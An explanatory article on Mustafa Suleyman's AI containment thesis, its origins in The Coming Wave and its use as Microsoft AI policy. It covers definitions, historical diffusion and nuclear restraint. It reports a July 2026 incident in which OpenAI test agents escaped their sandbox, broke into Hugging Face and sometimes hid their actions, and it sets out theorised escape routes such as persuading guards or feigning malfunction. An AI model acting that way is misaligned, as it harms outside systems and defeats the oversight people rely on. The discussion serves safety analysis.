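# The containment thesis: the argument that advanced AI must be contained, and its use by Microsoft AI

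## Where the containment thesis comes from

The containment thesis holds that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will spread to almost everyone, and may escape human control, unless people build the means to hold it back. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar argue that nearly every important technology has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely, and they expect AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) to do the same. These technologies could let a few people cause a catastrophe, but societies cannot simply give them up, because they need the medicine, energy and wealth the technologies promise. If this problem has a solution, it is containment, a combination of engineering, social rules and law that can limit a technology and, when necessary, stop it.

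Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that develops the company's own models. Since November 2025 he has led a team there that is trying to build superintelligence. He also describes this team's work in terms of containment, so the thesis is both a general claim about technology and Microsoft AI's declared policy.

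### Basic terms

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, developers cannot list in advance everything a new model will be able to do. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, which requires thousands of specialised chips. People in the field use it as a rough measure of how powerful a model is likely to be. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

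Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them refuse a customer or withdraw a model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An agent can therefore cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot at worst gives bad advice that a person still has to act on.

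Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want and what is good for them. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes it as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He treats containment, which means securing and controlling the system, as a separate task.

The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence cause more confusion. AGI usually means a system that matches human performance across nearly all tasks, and superintelligence means one that goes far beyond human performance, in one domain or in all. Suleyman's usage has shifted. In the book's glossary, AGI is the point at which an AI performs every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans", which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. Suleyman and Bhaskar use "artificial capable intelligence" for a stage below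 AGI, at which a system can manage a wide range of complex tasks but is still far from general. In the 2025 essay, AGI only has to match human performance, and superintelligence goes well beyond it. *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, an opinion piece by Suleyman, requires superintelligence to exceed human level at all tasks. Yet in the 2025 essay Suleyman also looks forward to a "medical superintelligence", which would outdo doctors at medicine but need not outdo anyone at anything else. A company that announces it is building superintelligence could mean either kind, and the risks are very different.

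### From DeepMind to Microsoft

Suleyman, born in London in 1984, came to AI from outside computer science. At 19 he left Oxford, where he was studying philosophy and theology. He helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for London's mayor, Ken Livingstone, and then went into conflict resolution. In the summer of 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. They aimed to replicate human intelligence in software when, as he recalls, almost no one was talking seriously about AI.

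Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Suleyman ran its applied work. One project cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent, and another applied AI to eye disease and kidney failure. In 2019 the company put him on leave over allegations that he had bullied employees and hired an outside lawyer to investigate. According to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*, he later apologised. He moved to Google as a vice president for AI products and policy and left in January 2022.

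Suleyman developed the book's argument during these years. A few years after founding DeepMind, he gave a presentation to about a dozen technology founders and chief executives in which he warned of lost privacy, misinformation, new cyberweapons and large-scale unemployment. He writes that he made the case many times "behind closed doors" over the following decade before deciding to make it in public.

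By the time he did, he was running a frontier AI company again. In 2022 he had founded Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Its product was Pi, a chatbot meant as a supportive companion. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues in a $650 million deal that Open Magazine described as effectively absorbing the start-up. Suleyman became chief executive of the new Microsoft AI, which at first focused on consumer products such as the Copilot assistant.

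### The book

The Bodley Head in Britain and Crown in the United States published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023. A later paperback has a new afterword and the subtitle *AI, Power and Our Future*. An AI system wrote the prologue, as readers then learn. Fourteen chapters follow in four parts. The first part covers the history of technology and how it tends to spread. In the second, Suleyman and Bhaskar describe AI, synthetic biology and related fields, the features that make them harder to contain than earlier inventions, and the incentives that drive their development. The third covers the nation-state and how the new technologies could weaken it. The fourth contains Suleyman and Bhaskar's proposals.

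The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman acknowledges the tension. He thinks the record so far counts against containment, but that the consequences of failure are so bad that people have to attempt it anyway. "There is nothing I want more than to be proven wrong here," he writes. But the need for containment isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it, so the case for hope rests almost entirely on the ten steps in the final chapter.

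At the launch he spoke with more confidence. That week he told Marketplace (2023), an American public radio outlet, that containment means always being able to slow a technology down. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* he called for governments to license powerful AI systems, and pointed to aviation, where strict licensing has made aircraft extremely safe. He also argued that control would remain possible because AI depends on physical chips and fibre-optic cables. But Axios cited a survey of 213 AI experts, only 19 per cent of whom felt confident that humans would stay in control.

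### From book to company doctrine

For its first two years the thesis was Suleyman's personal view. That changed on 6 November 2025, when he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team (MAI stands for Microsoft AI). In the accompanying essay, he set the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays mostly within particular domains and under human control. The timing was partly contractual. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had barred it from pursuing AGI independently, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, until the two companies renegotiated. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would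 be "a crazy suicide mission".

In December 2025, Suleyman promised in an interview that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He added that this was a novel position in the industry. In January 2026, he told other developers that containment should come before full alignment, the news site LatestLY reported on 11 January. He also said that the rush towards autonomous systems was blurring the difference between controlling an AI and securing its cooperation.

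On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a 38-page draft code of conduct for its models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* noted that it came out days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had renewed their calls to pace AI development. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reported a six-week public consultation, with a revised version due later in the year and use in model development to begin in 2027. Microsoft has not trained any of its current models on the code.

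That autumn, Suleyman added another condition in a post that Business Today covered in *Microsoft AI chief warns against machines gaining consciousness*. He wrote that if consciousness started to emerge during training, he would call on everyone to stop AI development until they could design it out.

Microsoft applies containment more narrowly than the book does. The book is about whole classes of technology and what states should do about them, while Microsoft's statements mostly concern particular AI systems and what the company will permit. Even if Microsoft contained its own systems, the technology as a whole would not be contained, because other developers could still build and release what they like.

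### A safety argument from a company chief

Unlike a philosopher or computer scientist who argues that AI is dangerous, Suleyman can carry out his own recommendations, or decline to. He accepts that responsibility in a chapter that his publisher reprinted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), where he writes of technologists that "more than anyone else it is up to us to face it". He also has direct knowledge of systems that outside researchers see late or never.

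But Suleyman also has an obvious commercial interest in the argument. Open Magazine reported that he put the cost of competing at the frontier at "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the next decade, and Microsoft's shareholders will want a return on whatever part of that the company spends. An executive in that position has reason to favour rules that a large firm can meet more easily than a small one, and to describe his own products as safe. One reason he has given for trusting AI companies also no longer applies to his own. In 2023 he told Axios that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of the older technology companies, and he cited their public benefit corporations as evidence. About six months later he left one of those corporations to join Microsoft, which is an ordinary shareholder-owned company and one of the older technology companies.

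None of this makes the thesis false, because whether technologies always spread is a historical question whose answer doesn't depend on who asks it. But the value of Microsoft's promises depends on what the company does when keeping them becomes expensive. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* makes this point about the draft code, which Microsoft calls a "north star" and does not present as a guarantee of how its models behave.

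### What AI systems can do in late 2026

In the book, Suleyman wrote that AI looked set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. Those three years have passed, and whether the forecast came true depends on which tasks one counts. Two episodes from 2026 give an idea of how far AI systems have come.

A mathematician at Anthropic believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, with the help of an unreleased version of the company's Claude model. TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* cautions that much work remains to produce a proof that people can read and other mathematicians accept, so the claim may still fail. Suleyman took the claim seriously enough to say that the industry was "crossing a threshold".

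The other episode took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models inside an environment that was supposed to isolate them. The models got around the restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack an outside organisation. Reuters reported that roughly 700 agents took part and that they sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called it "a warning shot" and said that the laboratories now needed to coordinate to make sure they kept control.

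Microsoft also makes such systems. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), the web page that opened the consultation on the code, appears alongside advertisements for the company's own models for reasoning, images, speech and transcription, and for an agentic coding model.

Suleyman had expected more time. In 2023 he told Axios that he saw no real harm at that stage of AI, and in another interview about the book he said that AI pursuing its own agenda would become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years. Whether the July break-in was a case of that is debatable, since the agents were working on a task that people had set them. But three years after he spoke, they got past the barriers that a leading developer had built to contain them.

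## What "containment" means

Suleyman uses "containment" to mean both limits on a whole class of technology and limits on a single AI system. He also borrows part of the word's older Cold War meaning. An argument that holds for one of these meanings may not hold for the others.

### Containing a technology

In the third chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman defines containment as an "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. Sometimes that includes preventing a technology from spreading at all. The glossary by Suleyman and Bhaskar adds monitoring, which makes sense because a government can hardly limit a technology without knowing who has it. Another passage from the book, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, adds that people should be able to steer technologies so that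 the effects reflect their values and the harms do not outweigh the benefits.

This kind of containment applies to a class of technology, such as AI or DNA synthesis, not to a single machine. It is an ability that a society can have without using. A country has contained an industry if it could shut the industry down but lets it run because it does more good than harm. A technology is not contained if it stays rare only because few people want it.

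Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the means of containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms, and elsewhere in the book they mention cultural and political ones. The technical part consists of safeguards that engineers build into code, laboratories and products. The cultural part is what the people who make a technology expect of each other, for instance that they report their failures openly. The legal part ranges from national licences to international treaties. Each part depends on the others. Safeguards only work if developers include them, and a law against dangerous models achieves little if inspectors cannot tell which models are dangerous.

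The problem that containment is meant to solve can arise even when a machine works as designed, because its inventor can lose control of how people use it. Suleyman's example is Thomas Edison, who invented the phonograph to record people's thoughts and to help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers only wanted music.

The definition leaves unclear whether containment has to limit the spread of a technology or only the harm it does. In his Axios interview, Suleyman counted aviation as a case of successful containment, but the book lists planes among the inventions that have spread. Both statements can be true only if containing aviation means preventing crashes while letting the number of aircraft grow. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in their box*, a review of the book, suggests that containing the damage may be the only kind of containment available in practice. That would achieve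 much less than the book's definition requires, though it would still be valuable.

### Containing a system

AI risk researchers used the word in a narrower sense years before the book. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines containment as any measure that restricts an AI system's ability to affect the rest of the world, so that it does not gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to mean an advantage large enough to dominate the world completely.

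Barrett and Baum call a measure confinement if developers build it into the system itself, such as a metal box that blocks the machine's radio signals or software that only lets the AI answer questions. Containment also includes measures outside the system, such as what they call AI enforcement, in which other AIs stop the dangerous one from gaining the advantage. Barrett and Baum also count as containment limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its successor.

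Barrett and Baum's definition sets a high bar for containment failure. It does not count the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though a security engineer would, because OpenAI's agents came nowhere near dominating the world. In current discussions of AI safety, however, containment generally means enforceable limits on what an AI system can do, reach or change, whatever its goals are.

One proposal for such limits is Guillotine, a hypervisor for powerful AI models. A hypervisor is software that runs other programs and keeps them apart from the rest of the machine. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports that its director, James Mickens, proposed Guillotine with Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. The hypervisor would have no outside network connection, enforce its limits in hardware and include fail-safes, like the containment structure around a nuclear reactor. The researchers assume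 that any advanced model could be rogue, so the operator does not have to establish the model's intentions first.

Containing a technology and containing a system also address different dangers. In a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Suleyman distinguished misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do harm, from autonomy, in which the model itself becomes dangerous. Limiting who can obtain a technology mainly reduces misuse, while limits on a particular system mainly address autonomy. An operator can also use limits on a system to refuse dangerous requests.

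### The Cold War analogy

On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a 5,000-word cable. As Shapiro (2023) recounts in a review of *The Coming Wave*, Kennan warned that the Soviet Union's commitment to communism made it inherently expansionist and urged the United States to resist its attempts to gain influence. He made the case publicly in 1947 in a *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X". The strategy became known as containment and guided American foreign policy for about forty years.

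In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) proposed adapting this Cold War strategy to a new threat. He had already told Axios that he didn't see technology as a Soviet-style adversary, but thought that keeping human control of AI would take the same kind of long-range master plan.

The comparison also has some basis beyond the planning. Kennan thought expansion was in the nature of the Soviet state, and Suleyman and Bhaskar think it is in the nature of technology. If they are right, a single ban or treaty will not be enough, and containment will have to last for decades.

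But technology in general, unlike the Soviet Union, has no government that other governments could threaten, bargain with or wait out. It spreads because inventors, companies and states all want what it offers, such as new medicines. The states that would have to contain it want these benefits too, whereas the United States in 1950 did not depend on Soviet expansion in this way. Kennan's policy also aimed to stop a rival from gaining ground, while the book's definition of containment includes the ability to shut a technology down. The analogy is therefore a reason to expect a long effort, but it is little help in judging whether the effort would succeed.

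### Containment before alignment

Suleyman and Bhaskar write in the book that without containment, discussions of a technology's ethical faults or possible benefits are "inconsequential". A review in Issues in Science and Technology describes containment as a necessary precondition for managing the coming wave, and counts this idea among Suleyman's distinctive contributions. In the book's argument, containment applies to AI and synthetic biology as a whole.

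In a post on X on 7 January 2026, Suleyman made a similar claim about individual AI systems. He complained that the industry was putting alignment before containment, as NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control* (2026) reported. He wrote that containment is about setting boundaries on a system, restricting its agency (its power to act on its own) and enforcing those restrictions, while alignment is about whether the system reflects human values and acts in people's interests. He called the two "not interchangeable" and compared alignment without enforceable limits to "asking nicely".

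Suleyman had not always put containment ahead of alignment. In his November 2025 essay, he wrote that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer about how to do this. A month later, he called both "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

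The best reason for putting limits first is that they do not depend on the system having safe goals. An engineer can confirm that a machine has no network connection with more confidence than anyone can yet determine a model's goals from its weights. Barrett and Baum were so unsure what safe goals require that their model left open whether developers would need all of several safety measures or just one. Ten years later there was still no settled method. According to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview recorded that June, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI advances from human level to superintelligence.

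Limits also give researchers a place to do alignment work. To find out how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm, they need an environment that keeps the harm small. This supports Suleyman's order as a sequence of work, in which researchers build the contained environment first and then test the model inside it.

It doesn't follow that alignment is worthless without containment. Barrett and Baum analyse the danger with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which failures must combine to cause an accident. In their tree a catastrophe needs six conditions at once:

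- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- people fail to give the system safe goals;
- the system does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The catastrophe happens only if all of these are present. A system with safe goals would not cause it even if it escaped, and a hostile system would not cause it if it stayed contained. So in this model, either safe goals or containment is enough if it works perfectly, and neither has to come first.

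Since neither will work perfectly, what matters is how the failures combine. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but some invented ones show the difficulty. The chance that a system has unsafe goals and also escapes is

P(unsafe and escapes) = P(unsafe) × P(escapes, given that it is unsafe).

Suppose that one system in ten has unsafe goals, and that every unsafe system tries to get out. Suppose also that the limits fail 1 per cent of the time with a system that isn't trying to get out, but 50 per cent of the time with one that is. The chance that a system is unsafe and the limits fail is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. A developer who had tested the limits only on cooperative systems would have estimated 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent, which is fifty times too low.

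The main case against Suleyman's order is that limits may hold well against a weak or cooperative system but badly against a far more capable one that tries to escape, which is when people would need them most. Barrett and Baum warn that even world-class containment may fail against some superintelligences. Drawing on Bostrom, they suggest that such a system could persuade its guards to release it, affect the outside world in a way its designers had not thought of, or pretend to malfunction so that someone switches the barriers off. These are possibilities, not findings. People also dispute whether anyone could contain such a system at all, and there is a proof that no general procedure can decide the question.

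Some kinds of containment also depend on alignment. If people rely on one AI to restrain another, the restraining AI has to be motivated to do it. Barrett and Baum argue that if an AI improved itself too fast for people to intervene, its initial design would be especially important, because nobody could correct it afterwards. Alignment work would then have to be finished before the self-improvement began, however good the barriers were.

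Suleyman could reply that restricting agency includes withholding certain abilities from a system as well as confining a capable one. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not working on autonomy or recursive self-improvement. An AI that cannot improve itself is easier to contain than one that can but is instructed not to. But developers cannot always tell which abilities a new model lacks.

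The order seems right for systems that are not much more capable than the people and software guarding them, because limits are easier to check than goals and make testing safer. The July 2026 break-in suggests that the margin is already thin. The order is less reassuring for a superintelligence that exceeds people at everything, since the limits might hold only until the system tried to break them.

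### Four test cases

The different meanings are easiest to tell apart in cases where they give different answers.

| Case | Containment of the system | Containment of the technology | Containment of a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile model on an isolated machine | Yes, while the barriers hold | No | No |
| A well-behaved model with public weights | No, except where a user adds limits | No | No |
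| A licensed laboratory whose model leaks | For the original, but not the copy | Partial before the leak, lost for that model afterwards | No |
| A ban on exporting advanced chips | No | Partial, in the target country | Partial |

If Guillotine or something like it works, a hostile model is contained without being aligned, and its operator is safe from it. But isolating one machine doesn't stop another company from building the same model and connecting it to the internet.

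The model whose weights are public, by contrast, may behave well when its developer releases it, but the developer can no longer enforce limits on its use. One user can run a copy in isolation while another gives a copy access to every tool available. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone with a capable open model can remove both its alignment and any contained environment. When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours called it trivial to strip out a model's safety training, Suleyman answered that it takes significant expertise. He also said that Meta's release that year of Llama 2, an open-weight model, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and that he was worried about models many times larger.

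A licensed laboratory can comply with the law and still have its model's weights stolen. Before the theft, the government could limit who built such a model and could withdraw the licence, which is part of what containing a technology requires. Afterwards, it can still punish the laboratory and control the next model, but it can't get the stolen copy back. The model need not have done anything for this to happen. Barriers that stop an AI from accessing outside systems may not stop a person from copying it, so a laboratory needs protection against both.

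A chip export ban is close to containment in Kennan's sense because it tries to hold back a country. It may slow the spread of powerful AI there, but it doesn't limit developers at home or what existing systems can do. Suleyman suggested to Axios that governments could apply the same thinking domestically and restrict who develops the most powerful AI, which would be closer to containing the technology. Containing a rival can also make AI harder to contain. The NonZero Newsletter argues that AI requires the United States to turn from confrontation with China to engagement.

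### How the meanings get mixed up

When a company shows that it can isolate its model, it shows only that this model can be contained under those conditions. The broader claim that people can contain AI also assumes that every other developer able to build such a model will isolate it too. Suleyman accepts this in the November essay, where he writes that every commercial laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. That assumption is far harder to establish than the engineering claim, and it is easy to miss when "containment" is used for both.

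Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by arguing that AI systems will escape because inventions always proliferate. If every important technology in history has spread, that is a reason to expect AI to spread too, but it is little evidence about whether a hardware barrier can hold one particular system. Technologies such as the printing press spread because people bought and copied them, not because the machines tried to escape.

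In 2023, Suleyman offered the reassurance that human control would remain possible because AI runs on chips and cables, but this argument has a similar gap. Governments can count, license or withhold physical equipment, which helps them limit who can build powerful AI. Whether a system that already has its chips will stay within its limits depends on the barriers around it and on its goals.

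## The claim that general-purpose technologies always spread

The case for expecting AI to spread comes mostly from history. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology since fire and stone tools has spread according to "a single, seemingly immutable law". In his essay of January 2024, Suleyman left out the "almost" and called it inevitable that AI would do the same. The argument runs as follows:

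1. General-purpose technologies, which people can use for many things across a whole society, arrive in waves together with the inventions that build on them.
2. Demand and falling cost reinforce each other and spread these technologies widely.
3. People who try to stop them nearly always fail.
4. AI and synthetic biology share the features that made earlier technologies spread.
5. AI and synthetic biology will therefore spread by default.

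The conclusion is a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes effectively, so it doesn't rule out containment. It also describes a tendency rather than a law, since Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that everything about a given technology is "contingent, path dependent" and shaped by chance and local conditions. Such a tendency can fail when conditions change, so the conditions in each case matter.

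### How a technology spreads

Suleyman and Bhaskar cite a study that counts only twenty-four general-purpose technologies in human history, including farming, bronze, the printing press, electricity and the internet. Seven appeared in the ten thousand years before 1000 BC, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. In their account, a useful invention attracts buyers, demand attracts competing makers, and competition improves the product and lowers its price, which brings in more buyers. The cheaper technology then becomes a component of new inventions.

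Printing is one of Suleyman and Bhaskar's main examples. In the 1440s Europe had a single press, Johannes Gutenberg's in Mainz. Fifty years later it had about 1,000, according to Suleyman, and in the seventeenth century European printers produced 500 million books. Suleyman and Bhaskar quote an estimate that the press made books 340 times cheaper.

The combustion engine spread much more slowly at first. Nicolaus Otto built a working four-stroke engine in 1876 and Carl Benz patented his car ten years later, but by 1900 Benz had sold only 1,709 vehicles, which gave little sign of how common the engine would become. Henry Ford's Model T of 1908 and the moving assembly line brought the price of cars down, and Suleyman and Bhaskar say there are about two billion combustion engines today.

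In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would criticise the wave metaphor as simplistic. One problem is that the metaphor leaves out human decisions, such as those to fund railways, build roads for cars and license printers. The mechanism itself is plausible, but it needs strong demand and a cost that can keep falling. If either is missing, a technology can stay rare for a long time.

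### Attempts to stop a technology

Suleyman and Bhaskar support the third premise with a series of failed attempts to stop technologies from spreading. Queen Elizabeth I tried to stop new knitting machines that threatened the knitting guilds, but mechanical looms later helped to start the Industrial Revolution. P2P Foundation's paraphrase of the book adds resistance to the crossbow, to the flying shuttle (a device that sped up weaving), and to outside technology in general under Tokugawa Japan and China's Qianlong emperor. None of these efforts worked "in the long run".

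The Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing were more complicated than the book suggests. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, point out that the Ottomans adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to permit printing in Ottoman Turkish. The first Turkish-Muslim printing house opened in Istanbul in 1727 with the sultan's support (Titleman, *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*). By then, according to Ayers in *Early Muslim Printing*, Istanbul's Christians and Jews had been printing religious texts for about 200 years, while Ottoman Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800.

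The Ottoman state allowed some uses of the press and held back others for a very long time, which is close to what Suleyman means by steering a technology. It does not seem to have tried to stop printing altogether and failed. It is also unclear how much the restrictions mattered. Titleman lists several explanations scholars have offered for the delay, including sultans' decrees and opposition from scribes, but also the lack of a market for printed texts and the difficulty of printing Arabic. If few people wanted printed books, the state had little to contain, and the case is not evidence about whether containment works.

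According to a book extract from the publisher Macmillan, Japan's rulers closed their country to the world in the 1630s, and it stayed closed for more than two centuries, until an American fleet under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. The policy ended because a foreign navy forced Japan to open, not because Japanese consumers overwhelmed it. A country that gives up a technology alone therefore risks domination by countries that keep it. This is a serious problem for any state that might restrict AI by itself, but it would not arise in the same way if all the major powers kept to the same restriction.

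### Nuclear weapons

The claim that technologies always spread is hardest to defend for nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after the first test, nine states have them, fewer than one country in twenty: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and, though it has never confirmed this, Israel. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states in the 1970s. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

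Secrecy isn't the main reason nuclear weapons haven't spread to most states. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that technologies are ideas and that nobody can eliminate an idea. In this case the idea spread, but most states still don't have the weapon.

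They lack the material for a nuclear weapon. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and weapon designers generally want about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to that level takes an industrial plant, today usually with thousands of centrifuges. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel. These facilities are expensive, hard to hide, and dependent on specialised parts that exporting countries can refuse to sell. International inspectors can also count the material.

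Suleyman and Bhaskar attribute the restraint partly to expense and complexity, and partly to a deliberate policy of the nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered other states help with civilian nuclear energy if they renounced nuclear weapons. Allies such as West Germany and Japan also had less reason to build their own weapons because they could rely on American ones.

Suleyman calls nuclear weapons "at best a very partial and uneasy exception". He points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the new states that want them and a long record of accidents. Suleyman and Bhaskar recount that in 1961 an American bomber carrying a hydrogen bomb crashed in North Carolina, and only one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms held. The accident is evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous to own, but it has no bearing on how many countries own them. Nuclear weapons have spread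 to far fewer countries than Kennedy feared.

Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI depends on an input that few can produce, in this case the chips needed for training, and export controls exploit this. But anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a warhead. A country that gives up nuclear weapons also loses little in civilian life, whereas one that gives up advanced AI could lose new medicines and much else that voters want.

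### Other technologies that people held back

Human cloning has been held back even though it doesn't depend on a scarce material. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries forbid it, though these laws have had little demand to restrain. Most people who want children have other ways to have them, and attempts to clone animals often fail or produce unhealthy offspring.

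The case of human embryo editing is less reassuring. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the twins born in China in 2018 after a scientist edited their genomes in breach of his profession's ethical norms. He later went to prison for it. Almost everyone in the field had followed those norms, but one person with the right skills was able to break them. That level of compliance would not be enough for a technology that could kill millions.

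Most states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of germ weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The ban may have held elsewhere partly because many generals doubted the value of a weapon that acts slowly and can infect their own troops. AI offers too many advantages for governments to lose interest in the same way.

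The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a clearer success. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though they were in wide commercial use. However, manufacturers could switch to substitutes, so consumers did not have to give up refrigeration.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people resisted despite strong reasons to adopt them. Its co-founder Katja Grace lists several in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). She argues that people often slow or abandon valuable technologies, and that those who call this impossible for AI have not looked hard enough. Her examples vary in strength, since farmers in the Americas grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale and many countries run nuclear power stations.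 But both technologies are far less common than they would be if only usefulness and cost mattered.

Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge several such cases and call them "glimmers of containment". They reply that these efforts dealt with highly specific technologies, sometimes only in certain places, and that none stopped a whole wave of general-purpose technology. This seems right, since nobody has ever contained something like electricity, but the reply considerably narrows their claim, from every foundational technology to a couple of dozen general-purpose ones.

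### A sample of successes

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, whose *Economic Transformations* (2005) contains a well-known list of twenty-four general-purpose technologies, define such a technology partly as one that eventually comes into wide use. Suleyman and Bhaskar likewise define a wave as the global diffusion of a generation of technology. These definitions exclude any technology that societies stopped early, so it could never count as evidence against the claim that general-purpose technologies always spread.

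Suppose, for illustration, that history had produced forty inventions with the potential to transform society, and that people had suppressed or neglected sixteen of them before they caught on. A historian who counted only the twenty-four that did transform society would conclude that such inventions spread 100 per cent of the time, when the true rate was 60 per cent.

Nobody knows how many inventions belong in the missing group. It may be small, because a technology that one country suppresses can reappear in another, as printing did. The bias also matters less for AI than for an untested invention. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, so it is too late for a society to quietly leave it undeveloped. The third premise still holds in a more modest form: people have rarely managed to reverse the spread of a technology once it has proved widely useful and is getting cheaper.

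Even that version of the claim leaves open whether the most powerful forms of AI, which concern Suleyman most, will spread beyond a few organisations. Combustion engines are used all over the world, but few countries can build the engines of a modern fighter jet.

### Whether delay counts as containment

If containment must be permanent to count as a success, every historical attempt will eventually look like a failure. The Ottoman restriction on printing in Turkish lasted almost three centuries, and Japan's closure lasted more than two. Governments preparing for a new kind of AI could use even a ten-year delay to develop vaccines and better computer security, or to find out whether the danger was real. Suleyman recommends buying time as one of his ten steps, so he has reason to count a long delay as at least a partial success.

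However, delay is useful only if people use the extra time, and it has drawbacks. Japan emerged from its isolation militarily weaker than the powers that had come to open it. A country that delays a medical technology also loses patients the technology would have saved.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty of timing controls on a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, governments can change the technology's course easily, but they don't yet know which effects will be harmful. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it, so controlling it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

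Rowe (2025), in *From the Page*, reprints a passage of the book that illustrates the first half of it. Early supporters of the car promoted it as good for the environment because engines would rid the streets of horse dung. They had no idea of global warming. By the time climate scientists raised the alarm, much of the world's housing, trade and work depended on cars. The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample, since governments acted late and still succeeded, but they had a substitute.

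AI is a little different, because many researchers have described its possible harms in advance. But a warning in 1908 that cars would one day kill over a million people a year would have been correct, and few governments would have banned the Model T because of it. Regulators who act early on AI will have to rely on predictions that other experts dispute, rather than knowledge of the harms.

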